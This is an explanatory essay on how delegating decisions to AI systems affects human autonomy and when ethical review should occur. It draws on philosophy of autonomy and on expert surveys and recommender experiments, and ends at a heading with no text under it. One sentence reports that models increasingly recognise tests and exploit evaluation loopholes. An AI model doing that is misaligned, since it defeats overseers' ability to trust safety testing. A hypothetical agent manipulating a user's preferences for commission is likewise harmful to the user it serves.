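# Human autonomy when AI systems make decisions, and when ethical review should take place

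## What it means for an AI system to decide, and what ethical review is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in many decisions that people used to make without them, such as which applicants a firm interviews, how a household invests its savings and whether a bank grants a loan. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers who study this ask how it affects human autonomy, which is roughly a person's effective capacity to act on her own beliefs, values and reasons. They also ask when, between the first idea for a system and its daily use, someone should carry out an ethical review, which means judging whether the system is a good thing to build or use.

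An AI system decides when its output determines which of several possible things happens, unless a person intervenes. It does not need to understand the matter or want anything. A thermostat also decides in this sense, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote, on a matter few people care to deliberate about. Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing the rule, so they often cannot state the rule themselves. They also apply these systems to matters that people do deliberate about.

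In a hypothetical case, Mara wants to buy a flat and lets an AI agent manage her savings. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps and can operate other software. Mara enters her savings goal and how much risk she will accept, and the agent then moves her money between accounts and funds and sends her a monthly summary. When she has enough for a deposit, she applies for a mortgage. Her bank uses a model that estimates how likely she is to repay and turns the estimate into a score. A loan officer sees the score, and the bank refuses most applicants who score below a cut-off.

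### Degrees of delegation

People delegate when they let another person or a system make a decision they could have made themselves. They can delegate a little or a lot.

| Degree | Mara's savings agent | The bank's model | What remains for a person to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing information | Lists her balances and each fund's fees | Lists an applicant's income and debts | Compare, choose and act |
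| Ranking | Puts the funds in order of fit | Puts the day's applications in order of risk | Choose, mostly from the top of the list |
| Recommending | Names one fund to buy | Marks an application "refuse" | Accept or reject |
| Deciding unless overruled | Buys on Friday unless Mara objects by Thursday | Sends the refusal unless an officer stops it within two days | Object in time |
| Deciding and acting | Buys, then reports the purchase | Refuses and notifies the applicant | Change the instructions, or complain afterwards |

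Some of these steps hand over more of the decision than others. Ranking already settles much of the choice, because Mara will never read about the fortieth fund on the list. The biggest change comes between recommending and deciding unless overruled, because silence then counts as agreement. If Mara ignores a recommendation, nothing happens, but if she ignores a notice that the agent will buy on Friday, the agent buys, even if she was ill that week or did not understand the message.

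These are formal powers, and people may not use them fully in practice. A loan officer who signs off every score has handed over more than her job description suggests. The degree of delegation can also change over time. Mara might begin by approving each trade and switch the approvals off after six good months, or let the agent move small sums alone while it still needs her consent for large ones. She may never have deliberately chosen to give up managing her savings.

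### The person who delegates and the person whom the decision concerns

Mara chose the savings agent, set its goal and can dismiss it, so it matters whether she understood what she was handing over and could still take it back. The bank delegated its decision to a model she did not choose. She has to live with the result and may not even know that a model played a part. In that case, it matters whether she can learn why the bank refused her, contest the refusal or go elsewhere.

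*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, makes much the same distinction between "AI users", who use or rely on a system, and "affected stakeholders", whom its decisions or outputs affect indirectly. At least one participant thought the distinction needed more emphasis, and wrote that a bank is highly vulnerable to a biased model, but the person who does not get the loan, who is not the user, is extremely vulnerable. The panel as a whole rated both groups as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, and assigned affected stakeholders little responsibility for addressing them.

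What happens in one position can also affect the other. The bank's model uses Mara's account records, which her agent's trades have shaped. If the agent moved her cash into a fund one month, the model may treat her reserves for that month as low. Her application may then suffer because of a choice she delegated to the agent and never saw.

### How widely people delegate

The available figures measure how many people use AI, not how many decisions they hand over to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week in February 2026. That number has grown since. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

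*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI, cites US Census figures on AI use. Among US companies with 250 or more employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. Across all US businesses, it was 22%. The study classes 96 of the world's 100 largest listed companies as deployers, meaning that they build AI systems into their internal work or into what they sell.

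All of these numbers include uses such as a clerk having a chatbot tidy up a memo, so they don't show how many systems belong in the bottom row of the table. Saeri and colleagues also cite a better hint, which is the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a longer task, the agent makes more choices between one human instruction and the next.

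Evidence about decisions that concern other people is even thinner. Participants in the expert survey named hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice as fields where such systems are spreading fast, and one mentioned organ allocation. These answers are expert opinion rather than a count of systems in use.

### What ethical review is

Ethical review is a deliberate assessment of whether and how a system should be built or used. A funder's panel, an ethicist on the design team or a public body can carry it out, and it can end in a refusal, conditions or a changed design. Several checks that people easily mistake for ethical review don't consider whether the system should be built or used at all.

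Safety testing looks for failures and harms under stated conditions. Suppose Mara's agent passes every test, never exceeding her risk limit or sending money to a fraudster. After five years, she might still be unable to say what she owns or why. Better returns may or may not justify this, but a test for malfunctions will not detect it, because nothing has malfunctioned. Bengio and colleagues likewise class risks to human autonomy as systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market, and put malfunctions in a separate category. They also report that reliable testing before release has become harder, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A review based only on test results would have the same weakness.

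Legal compliance means following the rules in force, and for AI those rules have gaps. Saeri and colleagues describe binding regulation as a patchwork that focuses on the developers of the most powerful models and lags behind what companies adopt. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Where no law requires a bank to explain a refusal, it may lawfully turn Mara down without telling her why, but an ethical review could still object.

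Universities and hospitals have research ethics committees to protect the subjects of their studies. If a university tried the savings agent on 200 volunteers, its committee would check that they had consented, could leave the study and would not lose their money. It would not normally consider what happens when two million savers use the agent, because those savers are not subjects of any study.

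### The stages at which review can happen

A system passes through roughly five stages, and reviewers can step in at any of them. In the idea and funding stage, a company or research funder decides whether a savings agent is worth funding. During design, developers choose the agent's goals and whether it needs approval before it sells. In testing, they try it on past market data or on a few hundred customers. First use begins when the company opens it to the public. Continued use is the long period afterwards, when customers form habits around the agent, the company updates it, and someone sees a new use for it, such as selling loans.

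In practice, the stages don't follow this order neatly. Developers return to design for every update while people are using the product. One company also often trains a model that many others use. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a vision model used by a hospital and a retailer. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, where lower accuracy on darker skin could harm patients. The retailer uses it to process returned goods, where fraudsters could fool it. Both control how they use the model but not how it is trained. The hospital's idea stage starts after the developer's stage of first use. A review by the developer, before anyone has thought of skin cancer or returned goods, can hardly settle what would be acceptable in either place.

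### How experts define and rank the loss of autonomy

The 2026 expert survey was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. For most questions, participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 of them said they knew about "loss of human agency and autonomy".

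The definition they used covers two ways people can lose autonomy. People delegate key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems make decisions that diminish human control. These correspond loosely to Mara's two positions. Either way, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". A separate entry, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers excessive trust in AI and dependence on it, and its definition also mentions compromised autonomy.

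Loss of agency ranked outside the top five both by severity and by how much it worried participants. The panel's top five by expected severity over five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. When all participants picked the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose the fifth-placed risk. Overreliance came eighth among the worries and twentieth by severity. Even assuming cost-effective countermeasures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

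The low ranking is weak evidence that the loss of autonomy matters less. Participants scored severity across ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. No area covered lost skills or lost control over one's own life, so an expert who feared those harms had to count them under a category such as human and civil rights. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change, and a five-year horizon also makes slow change look less severe. Splitting one worry between two entries probably reduced its votes, because participants could choose only three. The ranking does suggest that specialists see more urgent dangers before 2030, but they were specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

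They also disagreed about who is primarily responsible. One participant said users are, arguing that practical remedies depend on how critically people think when they delegate. Another said the developers of general-purpose models are, arguing that their design choices determine how much autonomy anyone downstream has left. In the documents that Saeri and colleagues collected, only four of the 100 largest companies, all in the information sector, publicly acknowledged this risk, while 41 acknowledged the risk of discrimination. Companies may, however, manage risks that they don't mention publicly.

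### Why autonomy and timing bear on each other

One participant in the Delphi study wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have settled into it. Another chose the loss of agency as a top concern because it will probably be neglected over the next five years, which may be the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes. These are individual opinions, but they describe a mechanism, and Mara's case shows how it would work.

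On the day she switches the agent on, no reviewer can observe how ten years of using it will affect her understanding of money. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Any new technology presents some form of this difficulty, which scholars of technology call the control dilemma.

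Losing autonomy can also weaken a person's ability to recognize the loss. When a drug damages the liver, doctors can measure the damage late by the same standard they would have used at the start. But after ten years with her agent, Mara may no longer be able to tell a sound portfolio from a poor one, and she may have come to think that sensible adults do not bother with such things. If a reviewer then asks whether she has lost anything by using the agent, she may sincerely answer no, and the agent will have helped to produce that answer. Similarly, once the bank's loan officers have stopped assessing applications themselves, nobody at the bank can judge whether the model scores them well.

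## Two sides of autonomy: acting on one's choices and having values of one's own

After ten years with her savings agent, Mara says she has lost nothing. Whether she is right depends on what it takes to have an effective capacity to act on one's own beliefs, values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value a person's own, and about how favorable circumstances must be for the person's capacity to count as effective.

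In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Prunkl (2023) also divides autonomy into an internal side, authenticity, and an external side, agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs and motives are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. She has agency when she can act on them, meaning she has real options and her choices make a practical difference to her life.

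A person can lose one side of autonomy and keep the other. When the bank refuses Mara's mortgage, her wish for a flat is still her own, but she can't act on it. Suppose instead that the savings agent's maker earns commission on certain funds and words the monthly summaries to make her like those funds. She can still buy and sell whatever she chooses, but she is acting on a preference that the maker engineered.

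### What each side requires

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman divides the internal requirements for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control, and freedom from severe illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether a person's motives are their own. Mara could reason flawlessly about funds and still fail to meet the authenticity conditions if an advertiser had instilled the love of risk that guides her reasoning.

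The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie divides the external requirements of autonomy into freedoms, such as practising a religion or voicing a political view, and opportunities, which depend on a person's circumstances and society. She adds that an autonomous person must regard herself as entitled to decide.

Prunkl lists ways in which AI could damage each side. Authenticity suffers when systems manipulate people, feed them falsehoods or narrow their options until they adjust their wishes to match. Agency suffers when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, when surveillance restricts basic liberties, or when a system overrides someone for her own good. Prunkl also puts the loss of competence to make decisions under agency, although competence usually counts as an internal requirement. Either placement is defensible, since someone who can't judge a mortgage offer has fewer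 real choices. The two sides therefore overlap, and the skills people lose by delegating decisions could belong to either.

Autonomy also varies in degree and scope. Christman separates basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from being treated like children, from an ideal that few people reach. He also notes that a person can be autonomous in general but not about one thing, as with an addicted smoker. It would be catastrophic for Mara if an AI system deprived her of basic autonomy, but losing autonomy only about index funds might be an acceptable trade-off.

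### What makes a desire one's own

Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential answer. People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Lecture notes from Pomona College contrast him with Frankfurt's "wanton", who has no view about which of his desires should move him. According to Frankfurt, neither has a free will, and a person acts freely when she is moved by a desire she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by. Frankfurt was explaining free will, as Christman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, but other philosophers adopted the idea as a model of autonomy.

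On this account, an AI system violates Mara's autonomy if it gets her to act on a desire she would rather not act on. A trading app would do this if its alerts kept her checking prices at two in the morning when she wants to be someone who sleeps. But if the app also taught her to admire people who trade all night, it would not violate her autonomy by this standard, because her desires at both levels would agree. This is a bad result for the account, and critics make the same point with a hypnotist who implants both a desire and wholehearted approval of it. If approval can be implanted, it seems to need approval from a higher level, and so on without end. It is also unclear what "identifying" with a desire means. Someone can acknowledge an addiction as part of herself without being free of it, and most people don't approve of every trait that is plainly their own.

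Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account but added a condition on the reflection itself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, it must have "procedural independence", meaning freedom from manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, among other obstructions. An AI system would then violate Mara's autonomy if it corrupted how she thinks about her wishes, for instance by hiding fees she needs to know about. It is hard to say which conditioning is unacceptable, since everyone's reflection has been shaped by something. Dworkin later dropped the demand that a person identify with her desires and required only that she be able to ask whether she does. An agent that made investing so automatic that Mara could no longer ask this would violate her autonomy under this version.

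Christman judges whether a desire is authentic by how the person came to have it. In his earlier work, a desire was authentic if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. He now asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on how she came to have it. Alienation here means disapproving of the desire or feeling a negative emotion toward it. The reflection can be hypothetical, so a system can violate Mara's autonomy without her ever finding out, by giving her a desire she would feel alienated from if she knew where it came from.

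These accounts are procedural, meaning that they place no limit on what an autonomous person may want, so a nun, a soldier and a day trader can all qualify. This protects people from being overruled by someone who merely thinks their choices foolish. It also has a drawback, which feminist philosophers have pressed hardest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who is entirely content to buy the clothes her husband prefers, move city for his job and count her own interests as less important than his. Paul Benson adds a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that appearance determines worth. Benson argues that this idea is so deeply ingrained that she would not have resisted it even if she had watched it take hold. She would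 therefore pass Christman's earlier test.

Substantive accounts deal with such cases by including values in the definition of autonomy. On the strong versions, nobody can autonomously want certain things, such as servitude. The weaker versions allow any desire but require attitudes such as self-respect or justified trust in one's own judgment. An AI system would violate strong substantive autonomy if it brought Mara to want subservience, which a savings agent is unlikely to do. It could violate the weaker kind much more easily, by correcting her so often that she stopped trusting her own sound judgment.

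Relational accounts of autonomy start from a person's ties to others and her place in society. Nearly everyone grants that these affect her ability to reflect, but some philosophers also make them part of the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person needs actual power over the important affairs of her life, so a feudal serf lacked autonomy however happily he accepted his lot. On this view, AI systems can violate autonomy without affecting how anyone thinks. They would violate Mara's if every bank in the country scored her with the same model and she had nowhere else to go. Andrea Westlund instead requires a person to be ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Mara would fall short if, asked why she holds her funds, she could say only that the agent had picked them.

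Some feminists also criticize the relational view. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues that making social conditions part of autonomy leads to perverse conclusions, including about paternalism. If people in oppressive conditions lack autonomy by definition, others have one fewer reason to respect their choices.

### The fox, the grapes and the recommender

The standard test for all of these accounts is Jon Elster's fox, who wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them and decides that he doesn't want them after all. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Elster uses the term narrowly, for a change that happens unconsciously to spare the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. It wouldn't apply if the fox changed his mind because he learned that the grapes were sour. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen use the term more widely, for wishes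 that people form by getting used to poor options over a lifetime.

Recommender systems, which predict what a user will like and select what to show her, could produce something similar. No one could search a large shop or video library without some such selection. The analogy with the fox is imperfect because he saw the grapes and wanted them. A user never sees most of what the system leaves out, so she has no frustrated wish to escape from, and her case looks more like Nussbaum's habituation than Elster's sour grapes.

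Suppose Mara looks for flats on a listings site. Its recommender shows her small flats on the edge of the city, because people with her income tend to click on those, and after four months she no longer wants to live in the centre. If the details of this case change, the accounts of autonomy no longer lead to the same conclusion.

| Account | She learns how the site chose and doesn't mind | She would feel cheated if she knew | She always wanted the edge of the city, but no site would have shown her anything else |
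|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous as long as she doesn't find out | Autonomous |
| Christman | Autonomous, if nothing distorted her reflection | Not autonomous about this wish | Autonomous |
| Strong substantive | Autonomous, since the wish is not servile | Autonomous, for the same reason | Autonomous |
| Relational, with options in the definition | Autonomous, if she could have found central flats | Autonomous, if she could have found central flats | Less autonomous |

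Whether Mara is autonomous on Christman's account depends on how strictly we read his "if". She reflects on her wish with the help of what the site has shown her, and she usually can't change its selection or inspect what it left out. On a strict reading, this distorts her reflection, and she is not autonomous even when she doesn't mind. On a lenient reading, hardly any recommender would violate anyone's autonomy. The substantive verdict depends on the example. A feed that taught a Black teenager to find lighter skin more beautiful would damage her self-respect, and a weak substantive theorist would object even if the teenager never did.

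### Experiments on ratings

The best-known evidence on whether recommenders reshape people's preferences comes from three laboratory experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), reported in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. The experiments tested for anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to drift towards a number they have just seen.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted their rating. In fact, the researchers had made up the predictions, showing some viewers 4.5 stars and others 1.5. Among those who saw the prediction before the episode, viewers shown the high number gave an average of 3.48 stars and those shown the low number gave 2.78. A control group that saw no prediction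 averaged 3.22. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the averages were closer, at 3.08 and 2.83, and the difference could be due to chance. People apparently followed the prediction because they believed the system was reliable.

The second experiment used a real recommender. It took in the ratings that 197 new participants gave to shows they knew and predicted how each would rate one they had not seen. The researchers displayed the true prediction, raised it by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5, or displayed nothing. They then measured

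rating drift = actual rating − predicted rating.

Average drift was +0.40 after a raised prediction and −0.12 after a lowered one. It was about the same with an accurate prediction (0.13) as with no prediction (0.14). In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the displayed predictions up or down by half a star, one star or one and a half stars. Ratings moved by an average of about 0.35 for each star of shift. The correlation between shift and drift varied widely across people, from −0.27 to 0.87, with a mean of 0.37.

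The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius and colleagues, concludes that the displayed rating anchors a "constructed preference", one that people form when asked for it. Bockstedt says in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020) that people report liking a thing more after a high recommendation, even a completely random one.

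This is good evidence that recommendations change what people report, but weaker evidence that they change what people like. Some viewers in the first experiment saw the prediction only after the episode had finished, so it can't have changed how funny they found the episode while watching. Yet the gap was about as wide, 3.43 against 2.88. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the anchor works while people are formulating their answer. They did not test whether the shift lasted.

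Prunkl cites the 2013 article as an early sign that preselection leads to adapted preferences, but this reads too much into the experiments. Participants watched what they were given and then reported a number, without having their options narrowed. To show adaptation, researchers would have to restrict what people see for months, restore the full range and check whether their old preferences came back.

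The experiments do bear on how anyone could find out what a person really prefers. Recommenders learn from ratings, so a rating that a system has pushed up is later used as evidence of the person's taste. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting ratings by algorithm after the fact is "very problematic", probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) found that displaying ratings graphically reduced the anchoring, though no design removed it.

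### What human autonomy is not

Engineers call a car or a drone autonomous when it operates without a person steering it. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* distinguishes this sense of the word from the human capacity to govern oneself. Mara's savings agent is highly autonomous in the engineer's sense, but that alone doesn't show whether she is less able to govern herself.

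Freedom is more closely related to autonomy. Philosophers often use "freedom" for the ability to act without constraint and reserve "autonomy" for the independence of the desires behind the act. What Prunkl calls agency includes much of what they call freedom. So when a procedural theorist says that a locked-out borrower is autonomous but unfree, and Oshana says that she isn't autonomous, they disagree partly about words. The rest of their disagreement is about whether an outside condition can still wrong a person who has come to accept it.

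A person can lose privacy without losing autonomy. If a bank clerk reads Mara's statements out of curiosity and does nothing with them, he invades her privacy but doesn't affect her choices or values. Privacy and autonomy are linked in practice, because personal data help a system find weaknesses it can use to manipulate someone.

Kant tied autonomy to dignity, arguing that people deserve respect because they can give themselves the moral law. But Prunkl uses "autonomy" to mean a capacity that can grow or shrink, whereas dignity is a standing that others must honour. A person whom a system has deceived keeps her full dignity, which is why deceiving her was wrong.

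Well-being is the easiest to confuse with autonomy because the two often go together. John Stuart Mill counted self-government among the elements of well-being, and the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan hold that people flourish when they experience their actions as their own. But someone who took over Mara's savings against her will, for her own good, might leave her better off. The usual objection to such paternalism is that it fails to respect her autonomy even when it benefits her.

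### Why policy documents ask for different things

Nearly every set of AI principles mentions human autonomy, but the drafters want quite different things from it. As Prunkl reports, the European Commission's expert group calls for no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wants to preserve the "capacity for human determination". Others demand control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them, or the protection of "human decision-making power". The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and a Commission white paper don't define the term at all.

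Prunkl traces the drafters' different concerns to the two sides of autonomy. Those who worry about manipulation are protecting authenticity, while those who insist on control are protecting agency. The remedies have little in common. Protecting voters from manipulation takes rules against covert targeting, while a passenger who wants authority over where a driverless car goes needs to be able to take the wheel.

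The explanation is correct but incomplete, because two drafters on the same side can still disagree. The expert group's word "unjustified" leaves open which influences are acceptable, and Frankfurt, Christman and Oshana would each define these differently. "Human decision-making power" is even vaguer because it doesn't specify which human. For example, a loan officer could keep full power over Mara's application without Mara having any.

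### Why autonomy is harder to measure than fairness

Prunkl has also compared autonomy with fairness, which developers can test once they settle on a measure. A bank might calculate, for each ethnic group, the share of reliable borrowers its model refuses. Critics can dispute the choice of measure, and several plausible ones conflict, but anyone with the records can calculate the result. Prunkl thinks autonomy has no comparable measure because it has many facets, varies with context and depends partly on the person's own experience.

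Prunkl therefore proposes applying Christman's test to users. Researchers should not only observe what people do but also find out whether they endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect critically on them. This would catch some manipulation that usage data miss, but it would also miss a good deal. Benson's student, for example, would endorse her beauty treatments. People also endorse choices they never made. In experiments at Lund University that Cavalli describes, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then handed them the other one. Most failed to notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it.

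Autonomy differs most from fairness on its internal side. An auditor can assess much of agency by counting how many lenders use the same model, how many applicants learn why they were refused and how often an officer overturns a score. But the auditor can't tell from any log whether Mara's views about money are still her own. Someone would have to ask her, and it would help to have her answers to the same questions from before she switched the agent on.

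## Whether handing over a decision gives up autonomy

Once Mara switches on her savings agent, she no longer chooses her own funds. A short argument concludes that this costs her some autonomy, however well the agent chooses:

1. An autonomous person decides important matters herself.
2. Whoever delegates a matter does not decide it.
3. So every delegation costs autonomy.

The first premise will appeal to anyone who thinks of autonomy as independence, as people traditionally have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Robert Paul Wolff relied on a similar premise when he argued that no state has a right to be obeyed. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) presents the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's reply to Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Much of that reply also applies to AI systems.

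Premise 1 is only about important matters, so the argument doesn't show that letting an agent reorder printer paper reduces autonomy. It shows at most that delegating an important matter does. Mara's savings are important to her, so the narrower argument still covers them.

### Choosing to rely on someone else

*The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) gives a reason to reject premise 1. If autonomy consists in identifying with one's motives after undistorted reflection, a person can be autonomous and still let someone else decide. In a 1988 book, Dworkin added that someone who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. If Mara has thought it over and would rather not spend her evenings on index funds, following the agent expresses her values.

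Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, adds that many people want to hand over decisions. Their attention is limited, and they know they lack information or have biases, so they would like a trusted institution to pick their health or retirement plan, and some would pay for this. An institution that makes them choose anyway overrides their wishes, which Sunstein calls "choice-requiring paternalism". *Affording Choice*, the New Rambler Review's review of his book on the subject, mentions satellite navigation as an everyday example of outsourcing decisions.

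Some AI researchers nevertheless build premise 1 into their standards. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support users' agency, rewards an assistant for handing important decisions back. In each of these tests, a user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. Models consistently declined in early versions, so the researchers made the tests harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. By Sunstein's standard, an assistant that refuses to decide for a stressed user who has asked it to is paternalistic. In defense, the paper assumes that current language models shouldn't be relied on for such decisions after one brief exchange, a worry about competence that would shrink with better systems. It also argues that the user becomes less the source of her own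 actions, which restates premise 1.

Sunstein thinks the choice between deciding and delegating depends largely on two factors, the effort of deciding and the damage from errors. This seems right for choosing a fund. But if only these factors mattered and Mara found dating tiresome, she should also let a sufficiently accurate system choose her husband.

### What the delegator still decides

Premise 2 does not account for how much a person can decide before she delegates. Mara decided to save for a flat and how much risk to accept, and the agent works within those decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, reports that its participants likewise judged how much of the work an agent should do separately from who should hold authority over consequential decisions.

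Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes an extreme case in which he had AI systems build an entire mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He knew what the app had to let people do and why, so he tested each workflow and looked at screenshots. When the text on one screen was too small, he told the systems that users had to be able to read that screen at a glance, a principle they could apply to later choices. He oversaw whether the app served its purpose and what reasons the systems gave for each choice, but never the code itself. This is one practitioner's account of his own project, and he admits that he could verify the systems' reasons only when they concerned the app's purpose. When they concerned the code, he could only read and question them.

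Goals and limits also leave a lot open. Mara's instruction to take "medium risk" doesn't settle whether she will own shares in tobacco companies. If she would have cared about that, the agent has decided something important that she never considered. So premise 2 is true only of the choices her instructions leave open.

### Whether autonomy passes from people to machines

People who make this argument often treat autonomy as a quantity, so that whatever the machine gains, the person loses. A group of engineers wrote in 1997 of a "transfer" of human autonomy to autonomous systems. Prunkl objects in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI* that a system can be autonomous in the engineer's sense without having beliefs or values of its own, so it can't receive what Mara supposedly gives up.

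Prunkl concludes that delegating a decision does not amount to giving up autonomy as long as it is voluntary and rests on informed consent. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Nobody forces her to ask him or to eat what he buys. AI systems can still damage autonomy, for example by denying someone a loan, but the damage comes from how they are designed and used, not from their running unsupervised.

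This answers the worry about handing over a decision, but it doesn't show when reliance is harmless. Suppose Sarah truly had no time and had to rely on John. Prunkl replies that people already depend on electricity and on one another, and that what matters is whether a dependence is "legitimate and morally defensible". She doesn't give a test for that, but Raz's theory of authority contains one.

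### Raz's test and its exception

Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that subjecting one's will to another's can be justified only if the authority serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, separates this view into three conditions. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that a person conforms better to the reasons she already has by letting the authority guide her. The second is that the authority bases its directives on an attempt to weigh those reasons. The third, the independence condition, is that on the matter at hand it is better for her to conform to her reasons than to decide for herself.

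Raz was writing about commands, and a savings agent acts on Mara's behalf, but his test still applies. She has reasons to keep fees low, to have a deposit within five years and not to lose money she can't replace. Suppose that when she managed her own savings, she sold in every slump and bought back at higher prices. If the agent avoids this, she conforms better to her reasons by leaving the trading to it. If the agent's maker steers it towards funds that pay commission, the agent fails the second condition even in a year of good returns, because its choices are no longer based on her reasons.

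The independence condition contains an exception that Sunstein's two costs leave out. Raz thinks that people partly create what is valuable in their lives by taking on projects, commitments and relationships, and in these matters deciding for oneself can count for more than deciding well. This plausibly applies to whether Mara should buy a flat or spend the deposit on a year at home with a sick father, even if the agent could predict better than she could which she would regret. It hardly applies to choosing between two bond funds, though people differ, and someone who loves picking shares has a reason to pick her own. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* likewise valued taking part in some activities for the experience itself.

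Moral questions may also fall under the exception. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* discusses the view that people have a duty to form their own moral beliefs, and so to bear responsibility for acting on them. If that view is correct, Mara should decide about the tobacco shares herself.

Raz adds that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to those under it. He compares following an authority with taking advice or using "technical devices", since in each case the person uses her own judgment in deciding to rely on it. Kirby argues that this comparison works only if the person must reliably believe that the authority meets the conditions, and that Raz does not maintain this requirement throughout his work. Delegation needs the requirement because, without it, a system that secretly managed Mara's money well would pass the test.

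Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that even if you would do better by following someone, that is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. This is a serious problem for a theory of the state, but it matters less here because Mara has no duty to obey her agent and wrongs nobody by overruling it.

### Conditions under which delegation preserves autonomy

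Sarah's shopping is an easy case for several reasons, only some of which Prunkl mentions. Sarah knows what she is asking John to do, she hands over only one week's groceries, she can go herself next week, and she can see from what he brings back whether he did well. Together with Raz's conditions, these features suggest that delegation preserves autonomy when it is informed, limited, revocable in practice, and made by someone who can still judge the results.

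To be informed, Mara needs to know roughly how the agent chooses, who pays its maker and what her instructions leave open. The delegation is limited if she keeps making the decisions that fall under Raz's exception herself.

A person who has delegated a decision to an AI system cannot in practice take it back if cancelling would cost her a year's savings in taxes, even if the system has a cancel button. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that keeping the final choice over whether to use AI-generated work does not by itself establish control over what the work does. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives the example of NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. Doctors can prescribe more than it advises, but those who do are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences.

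Raz requires that legitimacy be knowable, and the last condition extends that requirement over time. Mara may have had good grounds for trusting the agent in the first year, but updates change the agent, and she changes too. People also tend to check a system less as they come to rely on it. If she can judge how well the agent did in a year only from its own summary, she no longer has independent grounds for trusting it.

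These conditions protect only the person who delegates. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls propose that humans should stay free to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back, but Prunkl points out that it is unclear which humans they mean. If the bank hands lending decisions to a model, it could meet all four conditions and still leave Mara, the applicant, no better off.

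### The slavery contract and the Ulysses contract

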